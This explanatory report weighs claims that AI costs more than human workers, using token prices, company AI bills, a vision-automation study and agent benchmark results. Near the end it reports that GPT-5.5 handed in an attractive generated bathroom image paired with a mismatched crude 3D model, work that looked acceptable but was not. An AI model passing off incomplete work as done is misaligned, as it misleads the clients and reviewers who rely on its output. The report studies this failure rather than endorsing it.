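| Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days | A copy of the dashboard that The Information reviewed |
| Bosworth discouraged pointless AI use | An internal memo that journalists quote |
| Meta expected internal AI use to cost billions | An internal memo that The Information described |
| One company's AI spending tripled to over $15 million a month | Leaked material that 404 Media obtained |
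| Uber couldn't yet link AI use to useful features | Its chief operating officer, on a podcast |
| Tokens can cost more than an employee | Jack Gold, without a named case |
| Microsoft dropped Claude Code partly to save money | The Verge's reporting and the timing |
| A company spent $500 million in a month | An unnamed consultant, about an unnamed client |

### Whether prices rose "across the board"

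Published price lists don't support Urbain's claim that prices were rising "across the board". The table gives standard prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI, and two independent price trackers, UsagePricing (2026) and ModelPricing's *OpenAI API Pricing*.

| Model | Input | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 | $75 | May 2026 |
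| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | $5 | $25 | May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 | $3 | $15 | May 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 | $4 | May 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Late 2026 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | March and June 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | March and June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | Late 2026 |
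| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | Late 2026 |

Anthropic's Opus models became two-thirds cheaper with version 4.5, its Sonnet models stayed the same price, and its small Haiku model became 25% more expensive. Only OpenAI's most capable models clearly fit Urbain's description. A customer who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 paid four times as much for input, and one who moved on to GPT-6 Astra paid eight times as much. A customer who stayed with GPT-5 paid the same in June as in March.

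Balfour's comparison of $15 with five cents overstates the gap for many buyers. By May, the newest Opus model cost $5 for input, and models priced at five cents, such as GPT-5 Nano, are far less capable.

A higher price per token doesn't always make a task more expensive. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. To cost the same as GPT-5.5, Astra would have to use half as many input tokens and 40% fewer output tokens. OpenAI also doubles the input price of GPT-5.5 for requests longer than 272,000 tokens, which mostly affects agents with long records.

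Many customers' bills rose because the billing method changed. On 1 June, GitHub moved its Copilot coding assistant from a flat fee to credits based on token use, according to the software vendor Rework. Anthropic also changed its billing for large customers, in April according to AlphaSense, another vendor, but five months earlier according to Anthropic. In a Wall Street Journal report, which JL (2026) reposted as *Companies Begin To Ration AI For Employees As Token Costs Skyrocket*, Bradley Olson wrote that some companies' AI spending had doubled or tripled and that the new pricing had forced them to pay attention to usage.

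Suppose a company pays a flat $60 a month for each of its 100 employees, or $6,000 in total. Seventy of them use $10 worth of tokens a month, 25 use $60 worth and five use $1,500 worth. Under usage-based pricing, the company pays $700 + $1,500 + $7,500 = $9,700, an increase of 62%, even though the price per token hasn't changed, nobody is using more AI, and the company pays less for 70 of the 100 employees. Companies with few heavy users could save money from the change, so this increase didn't affect every company either.

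### How the bill rises while the price falls

The number of tokens per task has probably had the largest effect. AlphaSense puts the increase from chatbots to agents at up to 30-fold, which is close to Urbain's "dozens". Tom's Hardware puts it at more than 1,000-fold, but an agent that works for hours isn't doing the same job as a chatbot that answers one question.

A chat reply that uses 2,000 tokens at $10 per million costs two cents. An agent that uses 30 times as many tokens at half the price costs 30 cents, or 15 times as much. Whether that is expensive depends on what the agent did. It is cheap if the agent fixed a bug that would have taken a programmer an hour.

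Bain found that the cost of tokens fell by half from December 2024 to December 2025 while use grew "4.5 times". At those rates, a company that used 1 billion tokens a month at $10 per million would have paid $10,000 a month at the start, and $22,500 a year later for 4.5 billion tokens at $5 per million. Fortune reported Bain's figure as 450% growth, which would mean 5.5 times as many tokens and a bill of $27,500. Bain's wording is ambiguous, but the bill more than doubles either way.

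Rogelberg connects such figures to the Jevons paradox, named for an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper tokens can likewise increase total spending, because companies find more uses for them. But models also became much better during 2025, and companies would have used more of them even at the old price. The two effects can't be separated using Bain's figures.

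Bain also reports that the cost per task often stays flat. If that was true of the companies in its figures, each task must have used twice as many tokens when the price per token halved. Total token use grew 4.5 times, so the number of tasks and the bill both grew 2.25 times. On that reading, companies paid more because they gave AI more work.

The brief gives three reasons for the flat cost: companies keep upgrading to the newest model, agents take on harder work, and teams find more uses. More uses would raise the bill but wouldn't affect the cost of each task.

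Even after this growth, Bain puts spending on tokens in software engineering at only 1% to 2% of the cost of staff. It also describes a scenario, which it says is not a forecast, in which tokens make up 30% of the combined cost of tokens and staff. Bain writes that agents already cost more than offshore workers in a few areas, but it doesn't name those areas or give figures.

### How many tokens cost as much as an employee

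Gold told AFP that in some cases the cost of tokens can "exceed the cost of the employee within a month or two" because people use AI too much. This probably means that after a month or two with the tools, an employee's monthly token bill is higher than their monthly pay.

An employee who costs $120,000 a year costs $10,000 a month, or $476 a day over 21 working days. A software engineer who costs $330,000 a year costs about $1,310 a day. The table shows how many tokens a day would cost the same amounts, with the same mix as before (90% recently read text, 9% new input and 1% output) and with no discount for rereading. It uses late-2026 prices and leaves out the charge for storing text. Recently read text costs $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and Sol, and $1 for Astra.

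| Model | Employee at $120,000, with discount | Employee at $120,000, no discount | Engineer at $330,000, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 366 million | 57 million | 1 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 207 million | 46 million | 569 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 billion | 229 million | 2.8 billion |

Nobody could use 366 million tokens in a day by chatting, but agents can. An agent that makes three requests a minute, each involving 100,000 tokens, would cost 13 cents a request with Fable 5.2, or about $23 an hour. Two or three such agents running eight hours a day would cost as much as the $120,000 employee, and so would a single agent running day and night. It would take seven agents running eight hours a day to cost as much as the $330,000 engineer.

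Gold is right that this can happen. Huang and colleagues write that a handful of people at SemiAnalysis spend four- or five-figure sums a day on tokens. At $1,000 a day, that is $21,000 a month. In March 2026, Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, found the first users whose monthly tokens cost more than a junior developer earns.

But it is far from typical. In Jellyfish's data, the median user at a typical company cost $81 a month, up from $5 ten months earlier but still less than 1% of $10,000. Even at that growth rate, which is unlikely to last, the cost would take almost a year and a half to reach $10,000.

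Spending is just as uneven between companies. Huang and colleagues cite data from Ramp, which manages company expenses, showing that the median customer spends $136 per employee a year on AI. At the 90th percentile the figure is about $7,300, and at the 99th it is almost $90,000. The Next Web's figure for the "most AI-obsessed firms", $7,500 per employee per month, also comes to $90,000 a year. If their average employee costs $120,000, even these companies would spend less on AI than on staff.

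### Caps and continued growth

Many companies did limit spending. The Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’* lists Amazon, Walmart, Cisco, Uber and Meta among those that capped use, discouraged waste or pushed staff toward cheaper models. Most of the more than 50 companies that Huang and colleagues spoke to had a hard cap, from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at Workday and Stripe. Some heavy users at the manufacturer spent their $250 in four days, but at many companies most employees never came close to the limit. Huang and colleagues consider the headlines about Meta and Uber overstated and blame poor incentives at those companies. SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue, takes an optimistic view of demand.

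Surveys from the spring found companies reconsidering their use of AI more than cutting it. EY (2026) surveyed 534 senior leaders in the United States in April and May. Among those whose organizations used token-based tools, 98% said costs had led them to reconsider some part of their approach, which could mean as little as choosing a different default model. TechInformed notes that the results don't point to a broad retreat.

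KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,145 leaders in 20 countries and territories, found that they planned to spend an average of $188 million on AI over the next year, up from $186 million a quarter earlier (PPC Land, 2026). But nearly half had narrowed, delayed or paused their use of agents because operating costs began to exceed the value. Among American respondents, planned spending fell from $207 million to $202 million, and KPMG (2026) found that 36% had set usage or token budgets. Companies seem to have cut individual projects without cutting the overall budget.

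Later surveys sound more alarming. *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 28 October that 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans that year because of token costs. The figure comes from Cloudera, which sells data and AI software and benefits if companies worry about these bills. A company can also redesign a plan by switching models and still spend just as much. When McKinsey (2026) asked more narrowly whether operating costs had constrained the use of AI, about 20% said yes. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 17 November that more than half had costs well above their expectations, which shows that they forecast poorly but not that they cut back.

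AI spending has clearly grown. The share of American companies paying for AI rose from 46.8% at the start of the year to 50.6% by early June, according to Ramp's figures in Bove's article. Rogelberg cites an index from the firm Silicon Data in which spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's revenue, most of which comes from businesses, rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, after most of the stories about caps had appeared.

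A company can cap each user's spending and still spend more overall. Suppose 100 heavy users each spend $2,000 a month and 900 others each spend $50, for a total of $245,000. A $500 cap per user saves $150,000 on the heavy users. If the others then start using agents and spend $250 each, that adds $180,000, and the total bill is 12% higher than before the cap.

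## Very small teams whose AI bills rival their pay

In spring 2026, two teams of three or four people drew attention for AI bills that could match or exceed their pay. Amos Bar-Joseph, who runs the startup Swan AI, boasted about an invoice from Anthropic, and Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, posted a bill for $1.3 million. Both bills were for using finished models, not training new ones. Neither shows whether AI was cheaper than hiring, because nobody has measured how many people the same work would have taken. Steinberger's figure is also a list price, which he didn't pay because his employer sells the tokens.

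### Swan AI's invoice

Axios quoted one sentence of Bar-Joseph's LinkedIn post ("We're building the first autonomous business - scaling with intelligence, not headcount") but didn't give the amount of the AI bill. Other reports put it at $113,000 for a team of four, and Tech Brew described it as a monthly bill. These details are plausible but unconfirmed.

If the bill was monthly, Swan AI spent about $28,000 per person on tokens, slightly more than the $27,500 a month earned by a software engineer on Uber's median American pay of $330,000 a year. Founders of young companies often pay themselves much less. If each person earned $150,000 a year, the tokens would cost 2.3 times as much as their pay. If the bill covered a whole year, it came to about $2,400 per person per month, or 9% of the Uber engineer's pay.

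The comparison with pay also depends on what the tokens were used for. If $100,000 of the bill went to serving customers, only $13,000 could have replaced staff, about half of one engineer. The rest would be a cost of sales, which the company should compare with its revenue. Bar-Joseph's sentence suggests that AI was doing work employees would otherwise do, but most of the tokens could still have gone to running the product. Swan AI's revenue is unconfirmed, and it's unclear how the company has fared since April.

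### Comparing the bill with staff not hired

Catanzaro's team can't hire people to do the arithmetic that its chips do. But Bar-Joseph presents the AI bill as a substitute for hiring, so it should be compared with the pay of the people Swan AI would otherwise have employed, rather than the pay of its four current employees, which is the same either way.

If each of the four people costs $27,500 a month, pay and tokens together cost $223,000 a month, and the team spends 1.03 times as much on compute as on pay. Whether AI saves money depends on how many people the same work would need without it.

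| People needed without AI | Monthly pay without AI | Monthly cost with four people and AI | Saving from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $165,000 | $223,000 | −$58,000 |
| 8 | $220,000 | $223,000 | −$3,000 |
| 12 | $330,000 | $223,000 | $107,000 |

The ratio is 1.03 in every row. AI has to replace just over four people to pay for itself, and more if the four founders spend much of their time checking its work. A company that succeeds in using AI instead of hiring will also tend to have a high ratio because it has so few employees.

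It is easy to exaggerate how many people a small team would need without AI. A startup that could never have afforded eight more employees hasn't saved their salaries by using AI. If it would otherwise have left the work undone, it has to justify the AI bill by what the work is worth.

A smaller bill is much easier to justify. In *Weekly Update 497*, the security researcher Troy Hunt describes another team of three, which runs the data-breach service Have I Been Pwned. Hunt had spent $854 on Claude tokens over a couple of weeks and thought this looked less expensive next to the cost of an employee. That sum would pay someone on $120,000 a year for less than two days, so the agents were worth the money if they saved the team two days of work in that time.

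### Steinberger's $1.3 million month

Steinberger created OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and can handle email, calendars and other software. OpenAI hired him in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised at the time that the company would continue to support the project, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.

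On 15 May, Steinberger posted a screenshot of his account for OpenAI's API, the service programs use to send requests to its models. It showed $1,305,088.81 of spending in 30 days, for 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. A team of three had generated the requests with about 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the spending came to about $435,000 per person.

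OpenAI covered the cost. When someone on X asked Steinberger whether the company charged him, he replied "ofc not", according to *OpenClaw Creator Used $1.3 Million Worth of AI Tokens in One Month* (2026). He called the tokens a perk of OpenAI's support for OpenClaw.

The total also reflects Steinberger's use of Codex's Fast Mode, which costs much more than standard processing. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill would have been around $300,000 without it. The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI* puts the saving at 70%, which would leave about $390,000.

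Subscriptions would be cheaper still. Tom's Hardware estimates that a $200 monthly Codex subscription covers use that would cost $5,000 to $6,000 at API prices, so about 50 to 80 subscriptions would be enough for the same work. OpenAI can offer this price partly because most subscribers use far less than their allowance, and it might not let three people buy that many subscriptions.

OpenAI's cost of providing the tokens is unknown. Anthropic spent at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2026, and the table applies that share to the standard price. The table also assumes that the three people cost $500,000 a year each, or $125,000 a month in total.

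| Way of pricing the month's tokens | Amount | Ratio to the team's pay | Engineers at $330,000 a year for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price with Fast Mode | $1.3 million | 10 | 47 |
| Standard list price | $300,000 to $390,000 | 2.4 to 3.1 | 11 to 14 |
| Compute cost at 18% of the standard price | $54,000 to $70,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 to 3 |
| Codex subscriptions | $10,000 to $16,000 | about 0.1 | less than 1 |

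Fast Mode may use more chip time per token, which would raise the figure in the third row. As with the chips Nvidia keeps for itself, list price is the better guide if the tokens displaced sales. Still, the headline figure is the highest of several reasonable ones and the only one most people saw.

The number of tokens also overstates the work. At the standard price, the average is 50 to 65 cents per million tokens, while GPT-5.5, the model the team used most, costs $5 per million for new input. If OpenAI charges a tenth of that for recently read text, at least 97% of the tokens were probably text that agents were rereading, unless the team used cheaper models for much of the work.

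The total is also hard to reconcile with what Altman said a few weeks later. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), he puts the company's heaviest user at about 100 billion tokens a month. Steinberger's account used six times that, and even a third of its total would be double Altman's figure. Altman may have left out OpenClaw because OpenAI treats it as a sponsored project, or the two figures may come from different ways of counting tokens.

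### How OpenAI's support affects the comparison

Steinberger said he was trying to find out, "How would we build software in the future if tokens don't matter?" That is a reasonable experiment for a company that expects tokens to become cheaper. But it can't show what a team would buy if it had to pay, because someone with free tokens has no reason to stop adding agents when the next one is worth less than it costs. Fast Mode, for example, more than tripled the bill, and few teams would pay that much to have agents finish sooner.

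Steinberger spent much less when the money was his own. Shortly before he joined OpenAI, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was losing $10,000 to $20,000 a month on OpenClaw. The project was smaller then, so the free tokens explain only part of the growth.

OpenAI had reasons to pay other than avoiding salaries. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, OpenClaw had 3.2 million users, and OpenAI had begun letting them run it through a ChatGPT subscription for $23 a month. If 1.8% of those users took out an extra subscription, about 57,000 people, OpenAI would bring in $1.3 million a month. It would have to spend some of that on serving the new subscribers, but the tokens could be good value as marketing even if they replaced no engineers.

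Both men benefited from the publicity. A viral invoice is free advertising for a startup that wants to be known as an autonomous business, and OpenAI earns more when other developers copy Steinberger's methods. Some people on X dismissed the screenshot as marketing for that reason. The incentive doesn't make the figures false, but it affects which bills become public. Bills of $854 seldom make the news, and teams are unlikely to boast about wasting $100,000 on agents.

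Even so, Tom's Hardware later cited Steinberger's bill to support the idea that AI was becoming more expensive than the workers it was supposed to replace. No worker is known to have lost a job to these agents, and an open-source project that gives its software away would have been very unlikely to hire 47 engineers.

### What the agents produced

The agents reviewed pull requests, looked for security holes, merged duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. Some listened to the team's meetings and started building features that people mentioned. Steinberger said this automation let the team run the project "extremely lean". When someone asked about the return on the spending, he answered, "I'd say pretty high."

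The Next Web writes that the agents did the work of a mid-sized engineering team, but gives no measurement. If that means 20 engineers at $330,000 a year each, the team would cost $550,000 a month. The agents would then cost less than the team at the standard price but more in Fast Mode, before counting the time people spent supervising them.

A proper test would compare this team with a similar one that had fewer agents and more people, measuring the full cost of each team and the value of its output. OpenClaw's output is easier to examine than Swan AI's because its code is public, so anyone can count the changes and look for bugs. But there is no comparison team, and free software has no sales revenue to show how much users value it. When someone asked Steinberger whether the spending had produced anything useful, he pointed to the "millions of people enjoying OpenClaw", as PC Gamer reported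 in *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days*. Many of them had started using it before the month in question.

Quality is part of the output too. "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", a post by Peter Steinberger on the project's site, is about two releases in late April and what the team was changing as a result. Both releases came out within the 30 days the bill covered.

The project's next big release, OpenClaw 2.0, came out on 31 August with more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors, after almost seven weeks without a release, according to 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). As a rough estimate, if all of those changes date from the seven weeks and the team kept using $1.3 million of tokens a month, the tokens would cost about $133 per pull request, or 48 minutes of a $330,000 engineer's pay. At a standard price of $300,000 a month, they would cost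 $31 per pull request, or 11 minutes of pay.

Agents could plausibly save that much time on each change. But the calculation leaves out the work of the 933 contributors, most of whom were presumably unpaid and some of whom probably used AI tools at their own expense. Describing OpenClaw as the product of three people and 100 agents is therefore misleading. As at Uber, a count of code changes doesn't show how many were worth making.

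### Steinberger's spending by late 2026

In October, Steinberger put his token use at $10 million for a single month, as Cawley (2026) reported in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. That is nearly eight times the May figure, and a year at that rate would pay about 360 engineers $330,000 each. It isn't clear whether this was again a list price with Fast Mode, how many people shared the tokens or how much of the work was for OpenClaw.

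Steinberger reportedly added that "not all of that is useful". The quotation comes from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month* (2026), an AI-written summary of an InfoWorld article, so the wording may be unreliable. If it's accurate, the remark is more cautious than his claim in May of a "pretty high" return.

OpenClaw was still publishing new versions in October, and it announced during the year that it had become a non-profit foundation with a full-time team. The agents may have reduced the number of people the project needed, but it still hired staff as it grew.

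## Does the remark show that AI costs more than human workers?

No, because Catanzaro didn't compare the cost of the same work done by AI and by people. The studies closest to such a comparison have mixed results. AI coding tools cost a small share of a developer's pay and probably make software cheaper to produce, though the savings are much smaller than one would expect from the amount of new code. On freelance projects, the best agent in 2025 failed so often that hiring a person was cheaper. By November 2026, the best agent could cost less or more than a freelancer, depending on its cost per project and how long a client needs to check the result.

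### Fortune's argument

The best-known version of the claim is Fortune's article of 28 April, which Rogelberg updated in June. The headline attributes to an Nvidia executive the view that "AI is more expensive than paying human workers", which goes well beyond the sentence Axios printed. The reasoning in the article is roughly this:

1. Catanzaro's team spends more on compute than on its employees.
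2. For that team, AI is therefore more expensive than human workers.
3. Uber and Microsoft have also struggled with AI costs, so the problem is widespread.
4. An MIT study found that replacing people with AI usually doesn't pay, which confirms the pattern.

The remark doesn't show that AI costs more than human workers, because the team's compute and its employees do different jobs. The Uber and Microsoft cases don't show this either, since neither company has published what the same work would cost with and without AI.

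Om Malik writes on om.co that the remark is true but specific to one specialized team, and that it is "lazy" to pretend other companies' bills look the same. Even if they did, the bills wouldn't show whether AI or a person does a given job for less.

### What the MIT study measured

The MIT study that Rogelberg said "backs up these executives' experiences" concerns a different technology and a different kind of cost. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a company would save money by using computer vision, which is software that interprets images, for work that people do by eye. It doesn't cover language models, agents or the compute that a research team uses.

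They began with the U.S. Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and picked out 420 vision tasks, such as inspecting products for damage. They surveyed people who knew each task about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of a system with the same accuracy:

cost of the system = engineering + data + training + five years of maintenance, retraining and running costs

A company would automate the task if this cost were less than five years of pay for the time its workers spend on it. Svanberg and colleagues took their engineering figures from an earlier project, which cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain.

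Their example is a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients for spoilage takes about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages. At the study's discount rate of 5%, five years of those savings are worth about $65,000 today. Engineering the system would cost about $2.9 million, not including data or compute. The bakery would need about 220 bakers to recover that cost.

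Compute is a tiny part of the running cost in this model. Svanberg and colleagues assume that replacing an hour of human work takes at most one GPU-hour, which costs 34 cents, or 40 cents with an allowance for idle time. That price is from April 2023 and is for a far weaker GPU than the ones Nvidia's researchers use. The five bakers spend about 600 hours a year checking ingredients, so the system would use $240 of compute a year to replace $14,000 in wages. Automation doesn't pay at the bakery because the engineers needed to build the system are expensive, not because the chips cost more than the bakers. When Svanberg and colleagues raised the price of a GPU-hour to $1, their overall result changed relatively little.

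Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. Automation would save companies money on about 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Rogelberg describes the 23% as a share of roles in which vision is a primary part of the work, and Shibu describes it as a share of jobs. But vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of an occupation, so automating one would usually replace a small part of someone's job.

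The 23% depends heavily on who pays for the engineering. It would rise to 49% if companies got data and compute for free and needed only a small team, costing $165,000 to build the system and $122,840 a year to maintain it. Splitting the cost of a system among companies can help far more. If 1,000 bakeries bought the $2.9 million system together, each would pay about $2,900 over five years to save $65,000.

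Companies buy language models in much the same way. Anthropic or OpenAI pays to develop the model, and each customer pays for the tokens it uses. A customer may still have to connect the model to its own software, but it doesn't have to recover the full development cost from its own payroll savings. So the main reason automation didn't save money in the 2024 study mostly doesn't apply to today's agents.

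*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lets companies in its model automate part of a task instead of all or none of it. It estimates that a company acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, and that the share rises sharply when all companies can use one system. The two studies use different models, so the drop from 23% in the earlier study to 11% doesn't mean that AI became more expensive.

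Li and colleagues also explain why people often keep part of the job. Getting a system to good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but making it nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more. A company may therefore do best by automating the easy cases and paying someone to handle the rest. Any comparison between AI and human labor should include the cost of that person's time.

### AI bills and payroll

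A better argument for comparing AI bills with pay is that both come out of the same budget. Suppose a company employs 1,000 engineers at $200,000 each and starts spending $10 million a year on tokens. If its budget doesn't grow, it has to give up 50 engineers, even though the tokens cost only 5% as much as the staff. Uber has offset some of its AI spending with slower hiring, and Anuj Kapur, who runs the software company CloudBees, told Axios that job cuts may be "the only lever they can pull" to offset AI bills.

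But the trade-off doesn't show whether AI tools or more engineers are the better buy. In this example, the remaining 950 engineers can do the work of 1,000 if the tools raise their output by a little over 5%. For the same money, the company gets more work if the tools raise output by 20%, and less if they raise it by 1%.

Meta's layoffs in 2026 are an example of such a trade. Rogelberg reports that Meta planned to cut about 8,000 employees and cancel hiring for 6,000 open positions, partly, in the words of a company memo, "to offset the other investments we're making". If each position cost $300,000 a year, Meta would save $4.2 billion a year. That money could help pay for data centers even if AI did none of the work those people used to do. The memo is evidence that Meta wanted to spend less on staff and more on something else, but not that AI does their work more cheaply.

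Malik doubts that AI was the main cause. He points out that Meta had already cut close to 36,000 jobs since 2022 and that many of the new cuts came from troubled projects such as Reality Labs, its virtual-reality unit. Reality Labs lost $4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the cuts would save in a year if each position cost $300,000.

### Pricing a completed task

The better measure is the cost per completed task. This is the cost of one attempt, including the time spent checking it, divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

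Suppose a person can do a task in an hour for $100. An AI agent uses $6 of tokens per attempt, and a person at the same hourly rate spends 15 minutes checking the result, which adds $25, so each attempt costs $31. The agent is cheaper than the person if half of its attempts succeed, at $62 per completed task, but not if only a quarter succeed, at $124.

| Tokens per attempt | Review time | Share that succeed | Cost per completed task |
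|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 15 minutes | 50% | $62 |
| $6 | 15 minutes | 25% | $124 |
| $0 | 15 minutes | 25% | $100 |
| $12 | 15 minutes | 50% | $74 |
| $6 | 30 minutes | 50% | $112 |
| $6 | 15 minutes | 90% | $34 |

At a 25% success rate, the agent costs as much as the person even if tokens are free. Doubling the review time raises the cost much more than doubling the token price does. Keith Lee, a finance professor whom Rogelberg interviewed, expects AI to become competitive with labor as the price of inference falls. He cites a Gartner forecast that the price will fall by more than 90% over four years for a very large model. In this example, a 90% drop would reduce the cost from $62 to $51. Lee also says AI has to become more reliable and need less supervision, which would matter more here.

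A company can also let the agent try once and give the task to a person if the attempt fails. Each task then costs $31, plus $100 if the agent fails, for an average of $81 at a 50% success rate and $106 at 25%. Whether the company retries or hands the task to a person, the agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 31% of the time, because an attempt costs 31% as much as the human work. These figures hold only if the reviewer catches every bad result. A missed mistake can easily cost more than the task did, although people make mistakes too.

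*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents for office work, likewise warns that cheap, accurate agents can still fail to save money once companies count the time people spend describing, checking and revising the work. It also cites a finding that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of checking. If two agents both have a 50% success rate, but one takes 5 minutes to review and the other takes 15, each completed task costs $29 with the first and $62 with the second.

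Prices per attempt can be misleading. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), a test of how well agents develop mobile apps, lists prices and success rates for combinations of agent software and models. The last column adds an assumed 15 minutes of review at $100 an hour.

| Agent software and model | AI cost per attempt | Success rate | AI cost per success | Cost per success with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
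| OpenCode with GPT 5.1 | $0.02 | 6% | $0.33 | $417 |
| Codex with GLM 4.6 | $1.30 | 12% | $11 | $219 |
| Cursor with Opus 4.5 | $3.50 | 12% | $29 | $238 |
| OpenCode with Opus 4.5 | $9.33 | 2% | $467 | $1,717 |

OpenCode with GPT 5.1 costs almost nothing before counting the labor of checking 16 or 17 attempts to find a good one. Opus 4.5 costs seven times as much per success in OpenCode as in Cursor, so a company can't work out the cost of AI labor from the model's price alone.

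Failures account for most of the variation in time as well. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), five agents wrote practice tasks for training other models. Their sessions averaged 41 to 48 minutes, but each usable task took 202 to 410 minutes. A technical fault can have as large an effect on the bill. One agent's bill was $747 because its cache never worked, and with a normal cache it would have been about $168.

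Success rates have improved quickly on simpler office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of 690 workplace tasks in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. If each attempt cost $31, as in the example above, the cost of a completed task would fall from $72 to $32. At 97.7%, a company might also check only some of the results, though the remaining failures can include harmful ones, such as an email sent to the wrong person. The benchmark doesn't include the cost of having a person do the same tasks.

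### Agents and freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a real comparison because it uses 240 projects that freelancers were paid to do, including architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The freelancers reported a mean price of $632.60 and a median of $200, and the median project took them 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

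In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rates of its nearest competitors, Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

Mazeika and colleagues also report that an AI attempt cost $2.34 on average in 2025. At a success rate of 2.5%, that is $94 per accepted project, far below the freelancers' mean price. But evaluating an attempt took 11.4 minutes on average. If the client's time is worth $100 an hour, checking adds $19 per attempt, which raises the cost of an accepted project to about $850. The projects Manus succeeded on were also fairly cheap, and freelancers had charged about $290 each for them ($1,720 in total). So in 2025, AI was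 usually the more expensive option for this work, although the AI itself was only a small part of the cost.

The Center for AI Safety let agents in the later tests spend much more, up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The table uses $150 for both Fable models, which is an upper limit for Fable 5 and an assumption for Fable 5.2.

| Agent | Success rate | AI cost per attempt | Cost per accepted project, with $19 of review |
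|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $2.34 (average of all agents) | $854 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $1,070 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 | $409 |

At $409 per accepted project, Fable 5.2 would be cheaper than the freelancers' mean price of $633 but twice as expensive as their median. Its real cost per attempt may be well below $150, which would reduce the $409. But checking may take longer now. Mazeika and colleagues could evaluate the 2025 attempts quickly because many had glaring errors, and they expected evaluations to take longer as agents improved. If a client needs an hour to check each attempt, an accepted project would cost $605, only $28 less than the freelancers' mean price.

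A client can also try the agent once and hire a freelancer if it fails. With $150 of AI spending and $19 of review, the average project costs $540, a saving of 15%. That assumes the agent succeeds on projects of average value. If the projects it completes are worth only half the average, the client pays about $670 per project, more than the cost of using only freelancers.

The index measures savings with what Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation. For each project, it takes the lower of the freelancer's price and the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, then compares the total across projects with what the freelancers charged. The measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the time clients spend checking the work. It therefore shows what clients would save if they knew in advance which agent would succeed on each project, and they would save less without that knowledge.

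Clients can't yet leave the checking to another AI system either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on earlier models' work. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice.

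Mazeika and colleagues left out most kinds of content writing because AI could already do much of it. This makes agents look less capable than they are across all freelance work. They also left out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, which has the opposite effect. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

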